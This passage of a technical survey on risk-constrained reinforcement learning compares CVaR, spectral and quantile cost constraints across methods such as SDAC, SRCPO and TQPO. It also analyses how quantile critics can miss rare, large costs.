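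Kim and Oh suggest α = 0.125 to keep the cost within its limit with 95% probability. The 95% figure holds for Gaussian costs. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees only 73%.

Their experiments covered two locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah and Walker2d), the three Safety Gym robots and the Jackal, with five seeds. They compared the off-policy method at α = 0.125 with the same method at α = 1, which constrains the mean, and with TRC, CPO, WCSAC and other baselines. Both off-policy versions had higher scores and fewer violations than the rest. The tail constraint reduced total violations more than the mean constraint did in HalfCheetah, where it also lowered the score, and in the point and car tasks, but it made little difference in Walker2d and the doggo task.

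These totals count the steps during training with a cost of at least 0.5, so they do not show whether unsafe behaviour was concentrated in a few episodes. They also differ from the constrained quantity, because the cost in the navigation tasks rises smoothly as the robot approaches a hazard. A robot that stays 0.5 away from a hazard never enters it, but incurs a cost of about 0.047 per step, nearly twice the limit of 0.025. A low violation count may therefore be due to the wide margin in the cost function as much as to the tail constraint.

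### Multi-step targets for a distributional critic

The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) adds quantile critics and a way to handle several constraints. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) addresses a weakness of one-step bootstrapping, which is that errors in the critic's predictions carry over into its targets. Suppose a cost of 100 lies ten steps ahead and the critic predicts zero everywhere. A one-step target stays at zero until repeated updates have passed the cost back through the states in between, while a ten-step target includes it immediately.

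An n-step target adds n observed costs to the critic's predicted distribution for the remaining costs. SDAC mixes the targets for all n with weights proportional to wⁿ⁻¹, where w is a decay rate between 0 and 1. (Kim and colleagues call it λ, but here λ is the multiplier.) They use w = 0.97, so a target contains about 33 observed costs on average. With γ = 0.99, if every prediction is 10 too low, a one-step target is 9.9 too low, while the mixture is about 7.5 too low when the data come from the current policy. Each round therefore reduces the error by about a quarter instead of 1%.

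With older data, SDAC also multiplies each target's weight by π(a|s)/μ(a|s) for every later action it includes. A sequence that the current policy would be unlikely to follow then has little influence. To save memory, the algorithm builds the targets backwards from the end of a stored trajectory:

1. It forms the one-step target from the immediate cost and the critic's 25 predicted quantiles at the next state.
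2. It discounts the finished target of the next time step and adds the immediate cost.
3. It mixes the two distributions according to their weights and sorts the values.
4. It reads off 50 evenly spaced quantiles, which become the finished target for this time step.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution when the number of quantiles is unlimited and the sets of states, actions and rewards are finite. Longer targets have less bias but more variance, because they contain more random costs. In a test with two states, the distance between the learned and true return distributions after 25 iterations was 2.84 with one-step targets, 0.92 at w = 0.9 and 1.11 at w = 1. In the Safety Gym point task, a higher w led to fewer violations but a lower return. The two-state test is more direct evidence of lower bias, since a more cautious policy could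 also reduce violations.

### A tail measure without the upper quantiles

SDAC's distributional critic learns quantiles of the cost, but its constraint uses only the mean and mean square calculated from all of them. Like TRC, SDAC limits the mean plus k standard deviations. Calculating this measure doesn't require a Gaussian assumption, but it equals CVaR only for Gaussian costs. In the 90/10 example, the constraint would understate the tail at α = 0.1 even if the critic had learned every quantile correctly.

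Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not coherent, meaning it lacks some basic properties of a sensible risk measure. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 10 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The second never costs more than the first, but at α = 0.1 the measure is 14.3 for the second and 10 for the first. Kim and colleagues considered estimating CVaR with an auxiliary variable, but earlier experiments suggested that this destabilises training. Later trust-region methods use spectral risk measures or add a term for extreme values.

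### When several constraints fail at once

A policy may violate several constraints so badly that no permitted step can satisfy them all. Reducing one violation at a time is simple but can make another worse. SDAC instead searches for the smallest policy change that reduces every violation by a required amount and keeps the other constraints within their limits. It caps each required reduction at the most that one step could achieve if it targeted that constraint alone, so that a constraint with large gradients does not dominate. If the combined change is still too large, SDAC shortens it to fit the trust region.

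For example, suppose a policy has two parameters and a step can have length at most 1. The gradients of the two costs are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and both costs are far over their limits. A full step against the first gradient is (−1, 0), which lowers the first cost by 1 but raises the second by 0.6. SDAC computes the change (−1, −2) and shortens it to about (−0.45, −0.89), which lowers both costs by about 0.45.

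Kim and colleagues prove that such steps satisfy all constraints after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin and that each constraint is convex in the policy's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. The result also applies to the constraint functions themselves rather than the critic's estimates of them, so it does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraints when the critic underestimates the cost.

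### SDAC's experiments

The single-constraint tests used the goal and button tasks of Safety Gym with the point and car robots, five seeds and a limit of 0.025 per step. The baselines were CPO, off-policy TRC, the quantile version of WCSAC, and CVPO, a mean-cost method that alternates between finding a safe distribution over actions and fitting the policy to it. At α = 0.25, SDAC satisfied its constraint in all four tasks and had, on average, 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. Kim and colleagues count a violation when the summed cost exceeds the threshold, and total these over training. The 1.78 figure therefore reflects how often the limit was exceeded during learning, not the mean cost or CVaR of the final policy. An episode slightly over the limit counts as much as one far over it.

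SDAC earned the highest reward in the point goal and car button tasks, and WCSAC in the other two. WCSAC's cost barely changed with α. Kim and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC averaging the risk of individual states instead of measuring the risk of the whole return. The layout example shows the same weakness.

The SDAC paper attributes SDAC's advantage over off-policy TRC to its distributional critics, but its ablation suggests that they helped mainly with reward. SDAC also uses the critic to evaluate the new policy's actions directly, whereas off-policy TRC reweights the old ones, and this change seems to have helped mainly with safety. In the point goal task, a version with only the distributional critics earned about as much reward as SDAC but settled above the cost limit. A version with only the direct evaluation reduced the cost quickly but had the lowest score.

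Kim and colleagues tested SDAC with three constraints by training two four-legged robots, Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and the two-legged Cassie to follow velocity commands. Each robot had to stay upright, keep its body above a minimum height and move its feet in time with a set pattern. They compared SDAC with CPO, off-policy TRC and WCSAC, again with five seeds. SDAC had the highest reward and the fewest violations, and it needed 1.93 times fewer steps on average than the second-best method to satisfy all three constraints. (The 1.93 in TRC's abstract is a ratio of scores.) In a separate comparison, SDAC's combined step met the constraints sooner than reducing them one at a time.

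All these locomotion runs used α = 1, so the three constraints applied to mean costs. The result supports SDAC's method for combining constraints, but neither this experiment nor those with TRC and SDPO imposed several tail constraints at once.

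## Distortion risk measures beyond CVaR

CVaR gives equal weight to every cost in the worst share α and no weight to the rest. A designer may prefer weights that rise gradually, so that a catastrophic episode counts for more than a merely bad one. Distortion risk measures allow this. Each one is a weighted average of the quantiles of the cost:

R_σ(C) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) σ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

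The weight function σ is never negative, and its integral is 1. The measures in earlier sections are special cases:

- The mean has σ(u) = 1 at every level.
- CVaR has σ(u) = 1/α for u ≥ 1 − α, and zero below that.
- The quantile at level τ has all its weight at τ.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compares CVaR with two measures whose weights rise smoothly. The power measure has

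σ(u) = u^((1−α)/α) / α

which is 1 everywhere at α = 1 and 4u³ at α = 0.25. The other measure comes from a paper on pricing insurance risks that Shaun Wang published in 2000. In its standard form the weights are

σ(u) = exp(kΦ⁻¹(u) − k²/2)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of a standard Gaussian and k, which is zero or more, sets the aversion to risk. At k = 0 the result is the mean. For a Gaussian cost it is the mean plus k standard deviations, the quantity that TRC and SDAC constrain. For a lopsided cost the two differ, because Wang's measure uses the actual quantiles.

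### Two policies and five quantiles

Suppose a critic predicts five quantiles of the cost for each of two policies, and each quantile stands for a fifth of the probability.

| Level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The power measure at α = 0.25 gives the fifths of the cost distribution, from lowest to highest, weights of 0.002, 0.024, 0.104, 0.280 and 0.590. CVaR at 0.4 gives the top two fifths a weight of 0.5 each and the others zero.

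| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 | 14 |
| Quantile at 0.7 | 30 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 35 | 35 |
| Power at 0.25 | 34.5 | 38.2 |

B is safer by the mean, A is safer by the power measure, and the two have the same CVaR at 0.4. With a budget of 35, both policies satisfy the CVaR constraint with equality, but only A satisfies the power constraint. The power measure gives the highest fifth of costs about twice the weight of the next fifth, so B's cost of 60 counts for more.

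The α of a power measure is not comparable with the α of CVaR. Both measures have a maximum weight of 1/α, but CVaR applies it across the whole tail, so at the same α, CVaR is always at least as high as the power measure. At α = 0.25, CVaR is 38 for A and 50 for B.

### Coherence

A coherent risk measure has four properties. It never falls when the cost rises in every outcome. Adding a fixed cost adds the same amount to the measure, and doubling the cost doubles the measure. The measure of two combined costs is at most the sum of their measures. Every distortion risk measure has the first three properties, but the fourth requires weights that never decrease as the cost rises. Acerbi called measures with such weights spectral risk measures in 2002, and *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on their coherence to derive a policy gradient.

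A distortion risk measure with non-decreasing weights is coherent because it is a mixture of CVaRs, each of which is coherent. For example, a weight of 0.5 below level 0.8 and 3 above it gives half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2, which is 31.5 for A and 37 for B.

A single quantile doesn't depend on the size of any higher cost, because its weights drop back to zero above τ. The fourth property can also fail. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each with a cost of 100 with probability 0.08. The quantile at 0.9 is zero for each hazard alone, so a designer who checked them separately would find no risk. But at least one occurs with probability 0.154, so the quantile of the combined cost is 100. CVaR at 0.1 is 80 for each hazard and about 106 for the two together, well below the sum of 160.

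### One critic, many measures

A quantile critic is enough to compute all these measures for the policy whose costs it has learned. If the critic has fixed outputs, the algorithm multiplies each quantile by the total weight of its share, as in the example, and adds the results. With an implicit quantile network, the algorithm draws levels u uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages σ(u)Z_u(s,a), where Z_u is the predicted quantile at level u. The cost distribution depends on the task and the policy, not on the risk measure, so σ can be changed without training the critic further.

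The policy does need further training. If the designer replaces CVaR at 0.4 with the power measure, policy B goes from exactly on budget to 3.2 over it. The critic's quantiles show this overshoot, but they predict costs only under B. To meet the new constraint, the algorithm has to raise the penalty on cost and change the policy, and the critic then has to learn the new policy's costs.

### Spectral constraints on the whole episode

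Kim, Cho and colleagues, from the group that developed SDAC, introduced spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), which handles several spectral constraints at once. By contrast, SDAC's tests with several constraints limited only mean costs. SRCPO applies each constraint to the discounted cost of a whole episode, including the randomness in the starting state, so it avoids averaging the tails of different states.

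The difficulty is that a spectral measure is not an expected value, so the formulas that predict the cost of a slightly different policy do not apply. Kim and colleagues get round this with a dual form:

R_σ(C) = the smallest value, over all functions g, of E[g(C)] + ∫ g*(σ(u)) du

Here g is increasing and convex, and g*(y) is the largest value of xy − g(x) over all x. The integral does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed g the risk is an expected value plus a constant. With g(x) = max(x − s, 0)/α, the constant is s and the expression becomes the threshold formula for CVaR.

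Searching over all functions g is impractical, so SRCPO replaces σ with a staircase of M steps of heights h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … ≤ h_M. The function g then needs only M − 1 thresholds:

g(x) = h₁x + Σ (h_{j+1} − h_j) max(x − s_j, 0)

Kim and colleagues prove that replacing the measure with a staircase of M steps changes it by at most c_max σ(1)/((1 − γ)M), where c_max is the highest cost of one time step. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and the power measure at α = 0.25, it is 400/M, so guaranteeing an error below 0.25 would take a staircase of 1,600 steps. For Wang's measure with k above zero, σ(1) is infinite and the bound is uninformative, although a staircase may still fit well in practice.

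**The inner problem** is to find the best policy for fixed thresholds. Because g applies to the total cost, the policy needs the past cost as an input. After t steps, SRCPO adds two numbers to the state, b = γᵗ and e, which is the discounted past cost divided by b. The total cost is then b(e + future cost). A quantile critic predicts the future cost, and the algorithm converts each quantile to a total, applies g and averages the results. Suppose there is no discounting, the past cost is 20, and the future cost has policy B's five quantiles. The totals are 20, 20, 20, 30 and 80, so the expected excess over a threshold of 25 is 12. While the policy stays fixed, the same predicted quantiles can be used with any other g.

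The policy update mainly follows the reward gradient while all constraints hold, and otherwise mainly reduces the risks that exceed their limits. CPO and several other methods are special cases of this update with particular choices of the weights.

**The outer problem** is to find the thresholds. The best thresholds for a given policy are quantiles of its cost, so one approach is to alternate between the two problems. *Beyond CVaR* does this for rewards, with a closed-form update that computes the new function g from the learned return distribution. Alternating takes little compute, but it can stop at the wrong threshold. For example, suppose policy C always has a cost of 10, while policy D has a cost of 18 in a quarter of episodes and zero in the rest.

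| Quantity at α = 0.5 | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 10 | 9 |
| Threshold formula with s = 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Threshold formula with s = 0 | 20 | 9 |

An algorithm that minimises CVaR and starts at s = 10 chooses C. The 0.5 quantile of C's cost is 10, so the threshold stays at 10 and the algorithm never finds D. The same problem affects constraints. D satisfies a limit of 9.5, but at s = 10 both policies appear to violate it.

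SRCPO therefore learns a probability distribution over thresholds. It samples sets of thresholds, trains a policy for each set, and scores each policy by its expected reward minus a large penalty for violations. Sets whose policies score high become more likely to be sampled. This search runs alongside the policy training, so SRCPO doesn't have to solve the inner problem separately for every point on a grid. But the critic takes the thresholds as an extra input, so it has to learn the costs of a family of policies instead of one.

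### What SRCPO's convergence proof covers

Kim and colleagues describe SRCPO as the first algorithm for risk-constrained reinforcement learning with guaranteed convergence to an optimum. For the inner problem, they assume finite sets of actions and extended states, a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with a margin. For the outer problem, they assume a finite set of possible thresholds. The proof also uses exact advantage values, so it does not cover errors in the critic.

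The number b takes a new value at every time step, and e depends on the whole history of costs. The extended state space is therefore finite only if episodes have a maximum length and costs take finitely many values, and even then it can be very large.

SRCPO's optimality guarantee does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments. Kim and colleagues also removed the past cost from the inputs of the policy and critic networks, to make the comparison with other methods fair. The tested policies therefore could not respond to past cost, although an optimal policy may have to. They suggest that SRCPO did well because it alone guarantees optimality, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the version they tested.

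### SRCPO's results

The main experiments constrained CVaR at α = 0.25, with five seeds per method. They covered the goal and button tasks of Safety-Gymnasium with the point and car robots, and velocity tracking with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. The legged robots had the same three constraints as in SDAC's tests, but applied to the tail of the cost. The baselines included SDAC, SDPO, the quantile version of WCSAC, and two methods that estimate CVaR with an auxiliary threshold.

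In every task, SRCPO had the highest reward of the methods whose cost rate was below the limit. WCSAC had a higher reward in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limit, which Kim and colleagues again attribute to WCSAC averaging the risk of individual states. However, the training curves show the average cost rate, which is the cost of an episode divided by its length. A mean below the limit is a weaker condition than a CVaR below it, so these curves do not establish that SRCPO met its own tail constraints.

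In a second, more direct test of the choice of weights, Kim and colleagues trained policies for the point goal task with CVaR, the power measure and Wang's measure, at three levels of risk aversion each. They then chose levels at which the three measures led to similar cost rates and ran the trained policies for 500 episodes. The CVaR policy had the widest gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles of cost, as one would expect, because CVaR's weights do not rise within the tail. Matching the cost rates is a good design because it helps separate control of the tail from general caution. However, the evidence about the 99th percentile is weak, because only about five of 500 episodes lie above it.

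### Optimized certainty equivalents

Another family of measures keeps the single threshold of the CVaR formula and changes the function that follows it. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gives the definition for rewards. For costs it becomes

OCE(C) = the smallest value, over all thresholds s, of s + E[g(C − s)]

where g is convex and increasing. CVaR has g(x) = max(x, 0)/α. With g(x) = (e^{kx} − 1)/k, the result is the entropic risk, (1/k) ln E[e^{kC}]. At k = 0.05 this is 26.0 for policy A and 32.0 for policy B, so it ranks them in the same order as the power measure. Entropic risk is not a weighted average of quantiles, and it is not coherent, because doubling the cost can more than double the risk. But *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that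 all measures in this family are convex, which means that mixing two costs never gives a higher risk than the same mixture of their separate risks.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use these measures as constraints without any cost critic that learns a distribution. They apply the measure to the cost of a single time step, drawn at random from the episode with earlier steps more likely, instead of the accumulated cost. For a fixed threshold, the constraint then becomes an ordinary sum over steps. Write v for the constrained quantity at one step, such as speed, and d for its limit. For CVaR, the agent receives the modified reward

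r − λ(s + max(v − s, 0)/α − d)

Any standard algorithm can maximise this, and the agent does not need to know its past cost. Lee and colleagues use PPO. After each round of policy training, they collect new episodes, adjust s and λ by one small gradient step each, and repeat.

This simpler constraint does not account for how costs accumulate within an episode. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each violation has a cost of 1. One policy has 10 violations in every episode, and another has 100 in a tenth of episodes and none in the rest. If the violations are spread evenly over time, both policies have violations in 1% of steps, and the CVaR of the step cost at α = 0.3 is 0.033 for both. The CVaR of the episode cost at α = 0.1 is 10 for the first policy and 100 for the second. When a step can cost only 0 or 1, the step CVaR is the share of costly steps divided by α, up to a maximum of 1.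 Limiting it to a value below 1 is therefore the same as limiting the mean step cost to α times that value.

Lee and colleagues show that the Lagrangian version has the same solution as the original problem if, for every threshold in some region around the best one, some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin. Nobody knows this region in advance, so in practice the algorithm searches all thresholds, and its solution may be approximate. The convergence result guarantees only a point where further small changes to s bring little improvement, which may not give the best policy.

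In the navigation tests, the limit was zero, α was 0.3, and the only baseline was unconstrained PPO. The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task (point robot) | PPO reward | PPO cost | OCE method reward | OCE method cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 | 150.76 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Circle | 60.18 | 206.74 | 39.19 | 0 |
| Goal | 21.89 | 45.09 | 13.56 | 0 |
| Push | 0.93 | 38.48 | 2.42 | 0 |

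Zero cost is impressive, but a limit of zero makes the choice of risk measure irrelevant, since a mean constraint of zero also forbids every violation. Lee and colleagues point out that other PPO-based methods in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark did not reach zero, but those methods typically have a budget of 25, which does not require zero cost. Every episode also began from the same starting state, which removes one source of rare accidents.

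The method suits the speed tests better because speed matters at each step. Four simulated robots had to keep the average speed of their fastest 30% of steps within a limit. In 100 episodes after training, the learned threshold matched the corresponding quantile of the speeds. Individual steps may still exceed the limit because the constraint applies to an average. Training took 5 to 18 million steps, and Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for s and λ extensively.

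### Quantile gradients from samples

A quantile constraint is easy to interpret because it requires the episode to stay within budget with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, enforce one directly from sampled costs. Their algorithm, TQPO, also doesn't use a distributional cost critic. It keeps a running estimate q of the quantile and moves it part of the way towards the observed quantile of each new batch.

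To lower the quantile, the algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ:

gradient of q = −(gradient of F(q) with respect to θ) / f(q)

F(q) is the probability of a cost at or below q, and f(q) is the density of costs there. Sampling gives the numerator. The algorithm checks which costs exceed q and makes the actions that preceded them less likely. The density is hard to estimate, so TQPO drops it. Since the density is positive, this keeps the direction of the gradient but loses its size. The result is a fixed penalty of λ for any cost above q, whether it is slightly above or ten times as high. (The printed formulas penalise costs at or below q. This must be a misprint, as it would make policies less safe.)

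The method assumes a smooth cost distribution, but the distribution in the 90/10 example has no density. Its 0.9 quantile is exactly zero and jumps to 100 if slightly more episodes go wrong.

The "tilt" in TQPO changes how λ is updated. An ordinary update adds a multiple of q − d to λ. With a budget of 15, an early policy with q = 60 raises λ by 45 units per update, while a perfectly safe policy lowers it by only 15, so λ overshoots and the policy stays too cautious for a long time. TQPO scales upward steps by the recent share of quantile estimates within budget and downward steps by the share above it, with a small constant δ to keep both factors positive. If δ is 0.1 and every recent estimate is over budget, the factors are 0.09 and 1, so the upward step is about 4, while a perfectly safe policy would still lower λ by 15. Early policies may therefore stay unsafe for longer. Yang and colleagues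 gave the opposite advice for WCSAC, where they wanted λ to respond quickly.

Li and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum, but one step requires the objective to be strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which generally does not hold for neural networks. The proof also requires update rates that shrink towards zero, but the tilted rates, as printed, never fall below a fixed positive value.

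TQPO was tested on three Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 15 and five seeds. The main baseline was Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), which estimates the quantile by fitting a distribution to the cost.

| Task and target | QCPO return | QCPO episodes within budget | TQPO return | TQPO episodes within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
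| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO achieved higher reward in all six cases and came within two percentage points of its target, though it fell slightly short in three. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was near the budget, but fewer than 70% of its episodes stayed within the budget. Li and colleagues did not try PPO-Lagrangian with a tighter mean budget.

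At the 95% target in SimpleEnv, TQPO without the tilt earned 10.3, so most of the improvement over QCPO came from something else, presumably the sampled gradient. In DynamicEnv, TQPO without the tilt earned only 5.3, and the tilt accounted for most of the improvement. The tilt acts only on the multiplier, so a mean-cost method could use it too.

Sampling avoids the errors that bootstrapping can introduce into a learned distribution, but it needs fresh episodes from the current policy, and few of them reach the tail. In a batch of 20 episodes, only one would lie beyond the 95% quantile on average. TQPO's constraint, like any quantile constraint, does not limit how large that episode's cost can be.

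## How a quantile critic can miss a rare, large cost

Unlike TQPO, a quantile critic can reuse old data, but it may still miss a rare cost completely. This can happen because the critic has too few quantile levels, bootstrapping repeats the approximation at every step, the Huber loss biases the quantiles, or the replay buffer holds too few costly transitions. The first two problems can cause the critic to miss a large cost even when data are unlimited and the network fits them perfectly.

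### A chain of ten steps

Suppose an episode lasts at most ten steps. At each step, the agent has a 0.01 probability of incurring a cost of 100, which ends the episode. There are no other costs and no discounting. The agent gets through all ten steps without incurring the cost with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so about 9.6% of episodes are costly and the mean episode cost is about 9.6. The worst tenth of episodes contains all the costly ones and a few with no cost, so the CVaR at 0.1 is about 96.

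A critic with 32 evenly spaced quantile levels has each level in the middle of its share of the probability, so the highest is 63/64, or 0.984. At the last step, the cost is zero with probability 0.99, so every quantile up to level 0.99 is zero. Trained with the plain quantile loss and one-step targets, the critic correctly learns 32 zeros.

The error appears one step earlier. The target there is 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise it is the critic's prediction for the last step, which is zero. Because the target is zero 99% of the time, the critic again learns 32 zeros, although the true chance of a cost over the last two steps is 2%. The same happens at every earlier step, so at the start of the episode the critic predicts no cost, and its CVaR is zero for every α.

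A constraint based on this critic would be satisfied under any budget. Raising the multiplier λ wouldn't help, because the critic would predict zero cost for both the risky action and a safe alternative, making the penalty zero for both. A mean-cost critic would predict a higher cost for the risky action, so the penalty would favour the safe one.

The table compares several critics at the first step, assuming unlimited data. The multi-step targets work as in SDAC.

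| Critic | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 9.6 | 96 |
| Mean-cost critic | 9.6 | not estimated |
| Gaussian critic | 9.6 | 61 |
| 32 levels, one-step targets | 0 | 0 |
| 64 levels, one-step targets | 15.6 | 100 |
| 100 levels, one-step targets | 10 | 100 |
| 32 levels, two-step targets | 15.6 | 100 |
| 32 levels, ten-step targets | 9.4 | 94 |

With K quantile levels, the highest is 1 − 1/(2K), so the critic misses a cost that occurs with probability p per step unless K is greater than 1/(2p). In the chain, the critic needs at least 51 levels. If nearly the same overall risk were spread over 1,000 steps, with a probability of 0.0001 at each, the critic would need more than 5,000 levels.

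With 64 levels, the critic overestimates the risk. At the last step its top quantile is 100, and that quantile represents 1.6% of the probability instead of 1%. The critic rounds up again at each earlier step, so ten of the 64 quantiles are 100 at the first step. The CVaR there is nearly right, but the estimated mean is more than 60% too high.

Longer targets help because small risks add up over several steps before the critic approximates the distribution. Over two steps, the chance of a cost is 1.99%, just enough to affect the highest of 32 quantile levels. Ten-step targets cover the whole episode, so the critic approximates the distribution only once. SDAC's mixture of long targets should therefore prevent much of this error, although its constraint does not use the upper quantiles directly.

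WCSAC-IQN draws its levels at random, so it has no fixed highest level. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it could learn that the quantile at the last step jumps from 0 to 100 at level 0.99. But only about one sampled level in a hundred lies above the jump. The fastest of the network's 64 cosine waves also goes from peak to trough over a span of about 0.016 in level, which is wider than the 0.01 range above the jump. Later layers can sharpen the curve, but they aren't guaranteed to.

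### What repeated approximation loses

In the chain, the CVaR estimate falls to zero because the critic reduces the distribution to 32 quantiles at every step and then builds the next target from them. Without this bootstrapping, using so few levels would do little harm. With ten-step targets, 32 levels are enough to give a CVaR estimate of 94.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* explains why this happens with quantiles but not with the mean. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if its values at the next state and the immediate reward or cost are enough to calculate its values at the current state. The mean is Bellman closed, and so is the mean together with the variance, which is why the Gaussian critic in the table has the correct mean and variance even though its CVaR is too low. A finite set of quantiles is not closed. In the chain, a 1% chance of a cost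 of 100 has the same 32 quantiles as no risk, so no later calculation can recover the difference.

A critic that misses the tail can also lead the agent to choose the wrong action. The same paper describes a choice between two actions with exponentially distributed rewards. The first has a mean of 1 and a long upper tail, and the second has a mean of 0.85 and a long lower tail. Quantile learning chose the wrong action because its quantiles did not capture the tails. If the rewards were costs, a critic with three quantile levels would estimate the two means as 0.89 and 0.96. The agent would then choose the first action, which has the higher mean cost and the longer upper tail.

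More levels do reduce the error in the end. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that the gap between the learned and true quantiles, averaged over all levels, is at most

(highest possible return − lowest possible return) / (2K(1 − γ))

If each step costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return lies between 0 and 100. With 32 quantile levels, the error bound is 156, which is larger than that range and so guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 1 takes 5,000 levels. Even then, the CVaR at 0.1 could be wrong by 10, because the whole error may lie in the worst tenth of outcomes.

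The bound assumes the worst case at every step. If everything is deterministic after the first k steps, the bound is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, so for k = 10 and 32 levels it is about 15. Rowland and colleagues also show that evenly spaced levels minimise the general bound. But the bound covers the whole distribution, and a critic that only has to estimate the worst tenth might do better with more of its levels there.

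They also give an example of an overestimate, in which an agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, with γ = 0.9. With two levels, the critic assigned half the probability to a return of 20, the highest possible, although the true return is almost certainly lower. The top quantile was trained on its own prediction, as if the agent always stayed in the better state. If the rewards were costs, this critic would greatly exaggerate the tail. With 100 levels, the overall fit was close, but one quantile was still at 20.

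Bootstrapping can therefore make a tail estimate too low or too high. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors in higher moments, such as the variance, made the quantile critic too pessimistic in the bimodal spy game, and they cite the experiments in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). This evidence is indirect, because we can't infer the size of the error in the CVaR from an error in a moment.

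### The bias from the Huber loss

The figures in the table are for the plain quantile loss, but most implementations smooth it with the Huber function. This changes the result in the chain only slightly. With κ = 1, the costs of 100 at the last step push the top quantile up with an average force of 0.01 × 0.984. The zeros push it down with an average force of 0.99 × 0.016 × q, where q is the current estimate, because the loss is quadratic for errors below 1. The two forces balance at q = 0.64.

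The top quantile is no longer zero, but it does not depend on the size of the cost. It would still be 0.64 if the cost were 1,000. Each earlier step can raise the top quantile by at most another 0.64, so the CVaR at the first step is at most 6.4, while the true value is 96.

A larger threshold makes the estimate more sensitive to large costs, but the critic then no longer estimates a quantile. At κ = 100, all the errors fall in the quadratic part of the loss, so the critic learns expectiles. Its top estimate at the last step is about 39, although the true quantile at that level is zero.

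The Huber bias is usually less serious when a critic has enough levels. It shifts the solution of a single update by at most κ, but bootstrapping can accumulate these shifts to as much as κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100, far above the discounted budget of 0.8 in StaticEnv.

*Statistics and Samples* attributes the problem to how the standard algorithm builds its targets. The algorithm treats Huber quantiles, which summarize a distribution, as if they were possible costs or rewards. When the researchers treated expectiles the same way, the learned distribution narrowed with each update until it had almost no spread.

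Their remedy is imputation, which searches before each update for a set of sample values whose Huber quantiles match the stored ones, then builds the target from those samples. They tested it on a chain of 15 states, where each move forward had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start. The rewards were −1, 0 or 1, and κ was 1. Imputation greatly reduced the error in the Huber quantiles, but the test did not measure the error in CVaR.

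Imputation would not solve the problem in the ten-step chain. The stored values might show a 1% chance of a cost well above 1, but they are the same whether that cost is 100 or 1,000, so no search could recover its size. Yang and colleagues note that imputation could be added to WCSAC-IQN, but they leave measuring the bias and the benefit of correcting it to future research.

### Too few costly transitions

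In practice the critic also has to learn from a limited sample. Suppose the replay buffer holds 100 episodes from the chain. About 91 reach the last step, and there is a 40% chance that none of these is costly there. Training in batches adds noise. In a batch of 256 transitions, about 24 come from the last step, and 78% of batches contain no costly transition from that step. As the policy becomes safer, new costly transitions become rarer, and the buffer eventually discards the old ones.

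High quantiles are also harder to estimate than central ones. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point to a standard formula for the error of a quantile estimated from N independent samples:

standard error ≈ √(τ(1 − τ)/N) / f

where f is the probability density at the true quantile. In a tail the density is low, so the error is large. With 1,000 samples from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the standard error is about 0.3 for the median and 3.1 for the quantile at 0.99. NS and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that quantile regression tends to place high quantiles too low. They respond by fitting a parametric curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the tail.

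Quantile errors also shrink more slowly in a thin tail, where the density is low, because the average correction near the correct value is roughly proportional to the error multiplied by the density. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) includes this density in its description of how errors shrink near the solution.

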